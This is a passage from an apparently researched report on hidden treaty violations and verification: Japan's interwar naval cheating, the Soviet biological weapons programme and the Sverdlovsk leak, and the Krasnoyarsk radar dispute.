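Kobayashi blames the treaties for pushing the navy to put too many weapons on each ship. This explains *Tomozuru* well but the destroyers less well, because Japan designed them in the 1920s, when no treaty restricted destroyer tonnage. The navy armed them heavily to make up for having a smaller battle fleet.

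The repairs also took away some of what Japan had gained by cheating. *Mogami*'s design had seemed too good to be true partly because the ship was not strong enough. Her rebuilds widened the hull from 18 to about 20 metres and cut her top speed from 37 to about 35 knots.

### Other countries stretched the rules too

The United States completed the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at about 36,000 tons, although the treaty's limit for such ships was 33,000. It relied on a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack when a country rebuilt an existing ship. This reading was convenient and debatable, because both carriers were converted from unfinished battlecruisers. Britain also complained that American battleship modernisation broke the treaty, as Maurer notes.

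Italy's heavy cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons as well. In 1936 one of them, *Gorizia*, went to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and dockyard staff found that the ship was well over the limit. Britain learned this by luck, since it had no right to examine Italian ships.

### The charge about the mandated islands

After the First World War the League of Nations gave Japan a mandate to govern Germany's former islands north of the equator, including the Carolines and the Marshalls. Spennemann's *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia* traces the arrangement through the Versailles settlement and a 1922 treaty with the United States about the island of Yap. The mandate forbade Japan to fortify the islands or build military bases there, and the Yap treaty gave the United States the same assurance. The Washington Treaty's article on fortifications does not name these islands,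 and Japan's promises about them did not end with the naval limits in 1936.

Many Americans believed that Japan had broken the treaties early. *Japan's Mandate In The Southwestern Pacific*, a 1942 article in *Proceedings*, calls it common knowledge that the United States had not sent reinforcements directly to the Philippines because there were probably strong Japanese bases in the mandate. The article shows what Americans believed in 1942, but it is weak evidence of what Japan had built before 1937.

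Airfields and harbour works from the mid-1930s could serve both civilian and military purposes. TIGHAR's *The Islands of the Japanese Mandate in 1937*, which draws on Mark Peattie's detailed history, describes the islands' civilian government and the navy as two institutions with a complex and sometimes difficult relationship, though some accounts treat the government as a front for the navy. The clearer evidence of military construction comes from the end of the decade, and the navy formed a separate fleet for the islands only in November 1939. The charge that Japan fortified the islands before the naval limits ended is therefore unproven. Japan made the charge hard to refute by keeping most foreigners out, and the uncertainty may have helped Japan by making American planners more cautious.

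### Leaving the treaties

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. The London limits were due to expire at the same time, on 31 December 1936. Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, so it was ready to expand as soon as the limits expired.

When rumours spread in May 1936 that Japan was designing a giant battleship, the government denied them, but its designers had been working on one since 1934. The navy laid down *Yamato* in November 1937, at about 64,000 tons and with 18-inch guns, the largest on any battleship. Building her broke no agreement, because the earlier limits had lapsed and Japan had refused to sign the treaty that replaced them. Japan still kept the new battleships more secret than it had kept the illegal cruisers. A huge rope screen hid *Yamato*'s sister ship *Musashi*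 at Nagasaki, and official documents described the guns as 16-inch.

In 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan would not answer, so they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons without knowing *Yamato*'s true size. The United States used the new limit for its *Iowa* class. *Yamato* entered service on 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

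Although inspectors could have exposed the overweight cruisers, they could not have kept Japan in the treaties. Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) distinguishes arms control that is part of a political settlement from arms control that sets only technical limits. The Washington Treaty came with agreements on China and the Pacific, but the London Treaty did not. By then Japanese politics was turning against cooperation with the West, and in 1931 the army began its conquest of Manchuria.

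### What Japan had gained by December 1941

Six carriers launched the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Washington Treaty had allowed Japan to convert two of them, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, from capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan later broke the treaty by rebuilding *Kaga* in 1934–35 to about 38,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. *Soryu* and *Hiryu* entered service after the limits ended. Japan laid down *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku* after 1936 and completed them a few months before the attack. No treaty restricted pilot training or the navy's decision to use its carriers together as one striking force.

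Torpedoes were another legal advantage. At the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, the *Myoko*-class cruisers *Nachi* and *Haguro* sank two Dutch cruisers and a destroyer with 24-inch torpedoes, although their long-range gunnery was unimpressive. The treaties did not limit torpedoes, but the launching tubes had helped push these ships over the 10,000-ton limit, so in this case the violation helped Japan win a battle.

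Japan gained more from building close to its limits while the United States did not. Costlow argues that Congress put off new ships partly because it expected further agreements to restrict them, and that the resulting American weakness made deterrence more likely to fail. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), however, argues that neither Britain nor the United States would have paid for a naval race anyway. It also argues that the treaties limited even the cheating, since a 12,000-ton cruiser declared as 10,000 tons was less dangerous than an openly built 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. The second point is stronger, because Japan's cruisers exceeded their declared weight by a tenth to a third. It is harder to know what Congress would have paid for without the treaties.

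The eventual American response was far larger than anything Japan had hidden. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940 authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships, about 65 times the hidden tonnage of the 12 cruisers and 1.7 times the total that the treaties had once allowed Japan.

| | Japan's full treaty allowance (tons) | Added by the 1940 act (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 315,000 | 385,000 |
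| Aircraft carriers | 81,000 | 200,000 |
| Cruisers | 208,850 | 420,000 |
| Destroyers | 105,500 | 250,000 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 70,000 |
| Total | 763,050 | 1,325,000 |

These ships would take years to build, and the first *Essex*-class carrier joined the fleet only at the end of 1942. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. A government paper of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's "after next autumn" and that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. The American building programme was large enough to cancel Japan's gains, but it also gave Japan a reason to attack before the ships were ready.

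## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1972 to 1992

Outsiders can see much less of a biological weapons programme than foreign attachés could see of Japan's cruisers, which they could count but not weigh. The work goes on in laboratories and factories that look like those of a drug company. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, just as it was starting a huge expansion of its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated such programme any country has undertaken. Western governments learned its true scale only when one of its scientists defected in 1989.

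### A ban with no inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, then proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier talks had always covered biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States, as the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

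The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which entered into force in 1975, forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins in types or amounts that peaceful purposes cannot justify. It also forbids weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article II requires members to destroy any of these they already have or convert them to peaceful use.

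Whether work with dangerous germs is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A country may keep them to develop vaccines or protect its troops, but the same laboratory work is illegal if it is intended for weapons. Judging intent would be hard even with inspectors, and the BWC has none. It also created no organisation to oversee compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

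### Biopreparat and the military institutes

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and for four decades relied on germs found in nature. In 1971 a top-secret edict gave high priority to the military use of modern biotechnology, especially genetic engineering, and ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the most detailed account of how this decision came about. Zilinskas had earlier written the standard history of the programme with Leitenberg.

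Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, but it answered to the 15th Directorate, the defence ministry department that ran the whole programme. The country already had a large civilian industry making medicines and animal feed from microbes, which made the new organisation's cover believable. In 1974 the government also issued an open decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment. A second branch, Ekology, worked on diseases of livestock and crops and drew on institutes under the Ministry of Agriculture.

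*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities in the programme and nearly 50 other institutes and plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. According to Zilinskas, the programme turned 15 disease agents into weapons. Eleven, including those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, infect people, and the other four infect only animals.

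Estimates of the programme's staff and cost are poor. A review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the standard history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), gives a workforce of up to 65,000 people. That figure covers 1928 to 1992, so it does not show how many worked there at any one time. On cost, the publisher's description of the book mentions only "billions of rubles and hard currency".

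The numbers are so vague partly because the programme was more secret than the Soviet nuclear programme, since unlike that programme it was about to become illegal. Senior staff needed a special clearance. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993, and Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" appears nowhere in the two volumes of results. The defence ministry's documents are still classified. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat's scientists, who did not have the clearance to learn what the generals intended. Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought earlier accounts rested on few and often flawed primary sources.

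### Why the Soviet Union expanded the programme

Soviet leaders decided on the expansion sometime between 1969 and 1971, before the BWC existed, so the treaty did not prompt it. They signed the treaty knowing they would violate it. Moscow dropped its opposition to the treaty in the same year as the secret edict, but no available document shows whether the two decisions were connected.

Zilinskas traces the decision mainly to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, on science. He knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and biologists could not teach genetics properly until 1964. Ovchinnikov saw that the armed forces could pay for Soviet biology to catch up. He supposedly told colleagues that the party's Central Committee would never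 fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential backer, though several thought he had no real interest in weapons.

The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the programme since 1954. Some of his colleagues in the defence ministry thought it was achieving little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. The American decision to stop probably strengthened their case. Smirnov could answer them by arguing that genetic engineering would make the weapons far more effective and that the Americans were secretly working on it. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them largely to the ministry, so the claim received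 little political scrutiny.

It is less clear how many people in Moscow really believed that the United States was cheating. American officials let journalists watch the destruction of their stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. At compulsory briefings, KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet programme that American work was continuing. They usually said that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers had good enough information to know this was false. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects, and people further down had no way to check.

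Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that American intelligence spread false stories after 1969 to convince Soviet leaders that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret, although it was keeping its promise to stop. According to the *Bangor Daily News* article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they think Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they believed the United States was doing the same. They write that this "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax work. The deception explains the amount of anthrax better than it explains the original decision, for which Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons.

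The lack of inspections therefore hurt the side that complied as well. It let the Soviet Union hide its programme, and it left the United States with no convincing way to show that it had ended its own.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, stood in the south of the city. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from it, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that the victims had caught the disease from infected meat.

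The bad-meat story was believable because anthrax is a livestock disease that occurs naturally in the region, and people do catch it from bad meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, found the account plausible. He had reason to be wary of the US government's evidence, as he was a leading critic of another American charge of the time, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their account in detail in the United States and persuaded some of the American scientists who heard them.

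He then did more than anyone else to disprove the meat story. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and several colleagues, including the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from an official list of the dead, names on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and published their results in *Science* in November 1994.

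Meselson and his colleagues found the decisive evidence by mapping where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Cases caused by meat should have followed households and shops. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 km away. According to weather records, the wind had blown along that line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. The team concluded that an escape from the military facility had caused the outbreak.

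Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, provided separate evidence from tissue samples and notes they had hidden from the KGB in 1979. In 1993, they and two colleagues published findings from 42 autopsies. The damage in the victims' chests showed that they had inhaled the spores.

Early suspicions about Sverdlovsk were correct, but the Soviet Union kept them in doubt for 13 years by keeping foreigners away. Even proof of a leak would not have settled whether the Soviet Union was breaking the BWC, because the treaty lets a country keep anthrax for defensive research. Investigators would still have needed to find out how much anthrax Compound 19 was making and why.

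### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

That evidence came from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. He told British and American intelligence officers at length about a programme far larger than they had imagined.

The two governments raised their findings privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and did not announce them because they did not want to endanger his reforms. The journalist David Hoffman later found, in the papers of a Central Committee official, that a Politburo member had briefed Gorbachev on the programme in May 1990. Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) also describes how Soviet officials prepared sites so that foreign visitors would find no proof. A British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Its hosts denied everything, but the team came away more suspicious.

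Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was part of a Soviet group that made a return visit to American sites in December 1991. He wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own until the visit convinced him that they did not. He defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account of the Soviet programme than Pasechnik could. If his memory is accurate, a few days of access in 1991 provided the reassurance that the 1972 tour had not, though by then he may also have been readier to change his mind.

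Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In April 1992 he ordered an end to the offensive programme, and he publicly admitted that it had broken the BWC. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement promising access to the sites. Western teams visited some civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the defence ministry never let them into its institutes, and the arrangement collapsed. Zilinskas writes that the ministry undermined Yeltsin's order and kept its institutes running in secret. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia returned to the old position that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

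How long the programme stayed hidden depends on the starting date and on what counts as convincing evidence. A common estimate is about 17 years.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| BWC in force (1975) | Sverdlovsk outbreak (1979) | 4 |
| BWC in force (1975) | First US compliance report to Congress to address the matter (1984) | 9 |
| BWC in force (1975) | Pasechnik's defection (1989) | 14 |
| Signature of the BWC (1972) | Pasechnik's defection (1989) | 17 |

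The best estimate of the detection time is 14 years, counting from 1975, when the BWC became binding on the Soviet Union. By all of these counts except the first, a large programme had years to mature before anyone could have organised a response.

### What the secret weapons were worth

A weapon cannot deter an opponent that does not know about it. Zilinskas counts this among the disadvantages of secrecy, since the Soviet Union could have frightened others with biological weapons only by admitting that it had them. It had come close to doing so in February 1938, when the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that if enemies used gas or germs against the Soviet Union, it was "fully prepared" to use them too. The Geneva Protocol allowed such a reply, but Voroshilov's colleagues still thought he had been badly indiscreet. After the Biological Weapons Convention came into force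 in 1975, a similar speech would have amounted to admitting a violation.

Moscow hid its biological weapons but not its chemical ones, and it even exaggerated its chemical capabilities. American officials became very worried. Harold Brown, the defence secretary from 1977, expected the Soviet Union to use chemical weapons in a war even if NATO did not. Soviet generals did not expect much from these weapons, and a senior planner later said that they had been a secondary means of fighting, kept for retaliation. The biological arsenal could not have influenced American thinking in this way while it was secret, and there is no known crisis in which Soviet leaders tried to use it to win a concession.

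The programme might still have been valuable in a war, but its wartime purpose was never clear, at least to the people who built it. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed could only pass on what military colleagues had told them and guess at the rest. As they understood it, the General Staff imagined five kinds of war, from an all-out nuclear exchange to a local conflict with conventional weapons. Biological weapons had a plausible role in the three that involved nuclear weapons, and probably none in the other two unless the fighting went badly. In the worst case, they would have been used on an American population that had just suffered a nuclear attack, to stop the United States from recovering faster than the Soviet Union. Many of the scientists thought the main target was China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners after the border clashes of 1969.

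There are good reasons to think the weapons would have been devastating. NATO countries did not know what the Soviet programme had developed, so they had not prepared vaccines or treatments. Zilinskas thinks they would have been poorly protected even in a war without nuclear weapons. Diseases of cattle and crops could also have caused famine, and a society that had lost its hospitals and transport would have struggled to contain any epidemic. Someone who thought in 1980 that a major war was likely could reasonably have wanted such an arsenal, and an American official who knew about it would have been right to be alarmed.

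But being able to kill millions more people would not necessarily have helped the Soviet Union win a war. A germ attack on American survivors of a nuclear war would not have prevented American missiles from destroying Soviet cities. Contagious diseases could also spread to friendly or neutral countries, or return to the attacker. The United States had given up its own programme partly because it judged that biological weapons had little military use, and Smirnov's critics in Moscow had suspected the same. The strongest argument for the programme is surprise, since an enemy cannot prepare for an unknown disease, but that advantage existed only if the Soviet Union went to war, and only until the first attack.

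Whether the programme was worth running depended on the chance of an all-out war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden arsenal would be worth 200 units to the Soviet Union in such a war and nothing at any other time, and that the programme costs 5 units. If the chance of war over the programme's life is 1 per cent, the expected benefit is 2 units, which is less than the cost. The programme breaks even at 2.5 per cent, and at 5 per cent the expected benefit is 10 units, twice the cost. Generals who planned for war would naturally have assumed a higher chance than a finance minister. The calculation assumes no benefit in peacetime, which was true of these weapons, but a secret AI system might be very valuable in peacetime.

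The programme's results up to 1992 were poor for the state. It killed at least 66 people in a Soviet city and used up money and scientific talent that a failing economy needed. Those who gained were mostly insiders. Ovchinnikov got his laboratories, and Smirnov kept his directorate until he retired in 1985. Their gains help to explain why the government ran the programme for 20 years without a clear plan for using it.

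Exposure also did the Soviet Union little harm. When Britain and the United States finally got proof, they chose quiet diplomacy because they had more important business with Gorbachev. Iklé had predicted this sort of response almost three decades earlier. The eventual remedy, access to the sites, depended on Russian consent and ended when the Russian military withheld it.

### Russia today and the talks on verification

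The American government thinks the programme never ended. In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department (2025) found that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC, and described the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled". The public version of the report cites Russia's secrecy about its military institutes and expensive renovations at one of them, in Sergiyev Posad near Moscow, but does not name any weapon that Russia has made since 1992.

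Other specialists have been more cautious than the State Department. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says there is considerable uncertainty about how much of the old capability Russia has dismantled. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that the defence ministry kept a "residual ability" to maintain the programme "to an unknown extent" (quoted in Theriot's review for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*). In 2016 Zilinskas warned only that a new programme was possible. The State Department's finding may rest on intelligence that the government cannot publish, but the public evidence does not prove it.

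Outsiders can still do little to check on Russian laboratories, as a death in 2026 showed. An employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and officials gave conflicting accounts, the Atlantic Council reported in *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). No public evidence connects the death with weapons work. The State Department formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026), much as it had over Sverdlovsk 46 years earlier.

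BWC members have tried to add verification before. In the 1990s they began negotiating a legally binding protocol, but the talks broke down in 2001. In 2022 they set up a working group to try again, with verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report. The rest is harder to settle because the group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia both raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to legally binding measures.

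Even full agreement on the draft would not lead to inspections soon, because on verification it mainly sets out what a further working group would discuss. The current group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and its report goes to a review conference in 2027. In a message to the opening meeting, UN secretary-general António Guterres noted that the BWC still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

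Governments still accuse each other of violations. In May 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* argues that Germany's failure to submit its annual BWC declaration that year, for the first time in 40 years, reinforced the suspicion. A missing declaration is very weak evidence of a weapons programme, but Germany has no inspection report it can use to refute the charge.

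## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1979 to 1990

In about 1981, the Soviet Union started building a radar 86 metres high in the Siberian forest north of Krasnoyarsk. Unlike a germ weapons plant, which can pass for a drug factory, a building that size could not be disguised, and American analysts found it in satellite photographs in July 1983. The radar's location plainly broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The two governments spent the next six years arguing about what the radar was for and whether two American radars were just as illegal.

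### Why the treaty restricted radars

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 to stop each other from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each side relied on its ability to retaliate after a first strike, and a missile defence works best against a retaliation that the first strike has already weakened. According to a 1983 American intelligence estimate quoted in Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Soviet planners probably had little confidence in their own defences against a full American attack, but considerable hopes for them against a "degraded" one. A country whose rival built a nationwide defence would want more missiles to overwhelm it. After a 1974 amendment, the treaty allowed each side one defended site with up to 100 interceptors, and the Soviet Union put its site around Moscow.

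A missile defence needs interceptors, launchers and radars to track incoming warheads, and large radars take the longest to build. The Soviet radar at Pechora, of the same family as the one near Krasnoyarsk, took about nine years. The treaty's drafters relied on this slowness for warning, because a country that saw large radars going up deep inside its rival's territory would know years in advance that a nationwide defence was coming. Reagan's officials still explained the rule this way in 1988, in a paper attached to Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

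Early-warning radars complicated the rule because they use the same technology as radars that guide interceptors. Both are phased arrays, which steer the beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. Both countries wanted early warning because it makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the border, facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior because most of its coverage lies outside the country. Radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere, and the Soviet Union tried to use that exception.

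### A cheaper site inland

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the Soviet government approved a plan for a new generation of early-warning radars in September 1979. One of them, near Yeniseysk, was meant to close a gap in the existing network's coverage of the north-eastern approaches.

The Soviet Union put the radar at Krasnoyarsk mainly because it was cheaper, according to two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). They said a site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have complied with the treaty, but the weather there was brutal and there was no infrastructure to support the work. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk after much internal debate. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* (1990) adds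 that closing the gap in radar coverage legally would have taken one or even two radars in north-eastern Siberia, far from the main transport routes.

The officials knew that the site raised a treaty problem. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid it by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance radar. The label was partly accurate, since the radar would certainly have tracked some satellites, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and at Gabala in Azerbaijan. Savel'yev and Detinov say that nobody at the time imagined the political trouble to come. Koch and colleagues likewise found that Soviet leaders expected a mild American reaction. Some Soviet officials later called the decision a mistake made without the leadership's full knowledge. That is hard to believe, because the defence minister took part in it.

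### Discovery and the space-tracking story

The radar's transmitter and receiver buildings were already well advanced when American analysts spotted them. *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR*, a secret National Photographic Interpretation Center report from January 1984, compared them with the radar at Pechora at the same stage and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years before detection. The Soviet biological weapons programme took about 14 years to detect. The radar was deep inland, and its antennas faced north-east across eastern Siberia.

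The United States raised the matter that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's private forum for compliance questions. The Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. American analysts already had good reason to doubt this, because the tilt of a radar's antennas limits how much of the sky it can cover.

| Soviet radars | Main purpose | Antenna tilt |
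|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Disputed | 20° |
| Pechora and others of the same type | Early warning | 20° |
| Older "Hen House" radars | Early warning | 20° |
| Other "Hen House" radars | Tracking satellites | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° |
| Two older radars near Moscow | Managing a missile defence battle | 25° |
| New radar at Pushkino, near Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30° |

Radars built to track satellites combined antennas at several angles to follow objects across the whole sky, but all the antennas at Krasnoyarsk had the low tilt of an early-warning radar. The analysts concluded that the radar was for early warning and filled a gap in the Soviet network. The tilt is weaker evidence against a role in missile defence, since the tilt of the older Moscow radars differed by only five degrees.

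### Early warning or missile defence

The Reagan administration's public claims went further than its photo analysts' conclusions. The radar became the main item on a list of alleged Soviet violations, and the administration warned that Soviet missile defence work as a whole suggested preparations to defend the entire country. In 1988 twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, wrote to Reagan that the radar was probably meant for battle management, which means directing interceptors at incoming warheads. They pointed out that it was near important missile bases and that its inland location reduced warning time by at least six minutes.

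The radar's design made little sense for managing a battle, although a planner who cared only about early warning would have wanted the lost minutes. The radar was to operate at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern battle-management radars. Low frequencies suit long-range detection, but they give less accurate tracking, and nuclear explosions easily blind radars that use them. The CIA confirmed that the radar broke the treaty, but it also told Congress that the radar was "potentially quite vulnerable", as reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* in June 1986.

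A classified CIA study that year concluded that the radar was meant to close the last gap in Soviet early warning, and that its builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. According to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010), the government did not release the study until 2000, so public debate continued without it.

Soviet officials reached the same conclusion in private. In November 1986 Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, repeated the American charge in a speech. Vitaly Katayev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, prepared a note about the speech for his superiors, dated 24 December. He conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faces inward, and wrote that its purpose was to cover the missile threat from the north-east. Katayev had no obvious reason to mislead his superiors, and his account matches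 the CIA's. Many official papers he kept are now at Stanford University, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the note in translation.

In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, took several members of Congress, an American scientist and some journalists to the site. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and nobody interfered. They found shoddy construction, ordinary windows on most floors, no protection against nuclear blast and reliance on outside power. Anthony Battista, a technical expert in the group, said that it would be an early-warning radar if switched on, and "not a very good one, either".

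The administration had a better argument than battle management, which was that the rule protected the years of warning before a nationwide defence, and any illegal radar shortened that warning, whatever its builders intended. But one radar did not shorten it much. In 1988 the Pentagon's own missile defence office estimated that even if the treaty ended at once, the Soviet Union would need until after 2000 to build a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors. The United States would have had about 12 years to respond, and could have done so fairly cheaply with decoys and other devices for getting warheads past a defence. For 1991 the government requested only $100 million for its main research programme on such devices, which was 2 per cent of what it wanted for missile defence research and a small sum for a government that expected a Soviet breakout.

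### The American radars at Thule and Fylingdales

Soon after the United States complained about Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union complained about two American radar sites, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in northern England. Both had early-warning radars when the treaty was signed, and the treaty allowed them to stay. In the 1980s the United States began to replace these radars with large phased arrays. The new radar at Thule began operating in 1987, and construction at Fylingdales began in 1989.

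The two sides disputed the legal meaning of the facts, not the facts themselves. The United States said it was modernising permitted radars. The British government agreed, and a minister told Parliament in July 1987 that the treaty did not prohibit modernising radars that predated it (Hansard). The Soviet Union replied that these were new radars of a type the treaty specifically restricted, and that neither stood on the edge of American territory.

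The Soviet case was quite strong on the treaty's wording. Three members of the American team that negotiated the treaty, including its head, Gerard Smith, thought the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales were probably violations, though a fourth, Sidney Graybeal, defended them. John Rhinelander, the team's legal adviser, rated Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70 on a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 100 (the clearest violation). The US Air Force had told Congress in 1980 that it would not build phased arrays at the two sites, partly because of "potential ABM Treaty conflicts".

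The military case against the American radars was much weaker. They were too far from the United States to do much to defend it, and Fischer (1993), in *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*, argues that the work there did not violate the spirit of the treaty. So the countercharge, though legally reasonable, did not excuse Krasnoyarsk. Soviet leaders used it mainly for bargaining. In a memo of 21 November 1987, six of them, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that both sides mothball their disputed radars and drop their claims (National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*).

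### Six years of bargaining

Another dispute made a settlement harder. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based defences did not cover new technologies such as lasers. This would have allowed more tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on nationwide missile defence. Most of the treaty's American negotiators rejected the new reading, and from late 1987 Congress barred tests that depended on it. Moscow repeatedly offered to give up the radar if Washington returned to the traditional reading.

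| Date | Soviet step or offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building the radar | United States gives up the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales |
| October 1987 | Building stops | None |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the equipment but keep the building | United States keeps to the traditional reading |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space research centre | The radar stays |
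| May 1989 | Dismantle the whole radar | United States keeps to the traditional reading |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the whole radar | None |

Washington insisted throughout on complete dismantling without conditions, but it had trouble deciding what to do if Moscow refused. In July 1988, five years after the radar was detected, Reagan's advisers debated whether to call it a "material breach", which would have given the United States a legal basis for suspending parts of the treaty. Most thought it qualified. But according to the paper that Powell sent to Reagan, the government had no military response in mind and no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. Opponents of the declaration warned that making it and then doing nothing would look weak, and the administration still had no good answer to Iklé's question about what comes after detection.

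The United States could withhold something Gorbachev needed, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons (the future START agreement). At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, American delegates said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In September 1989, Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar.

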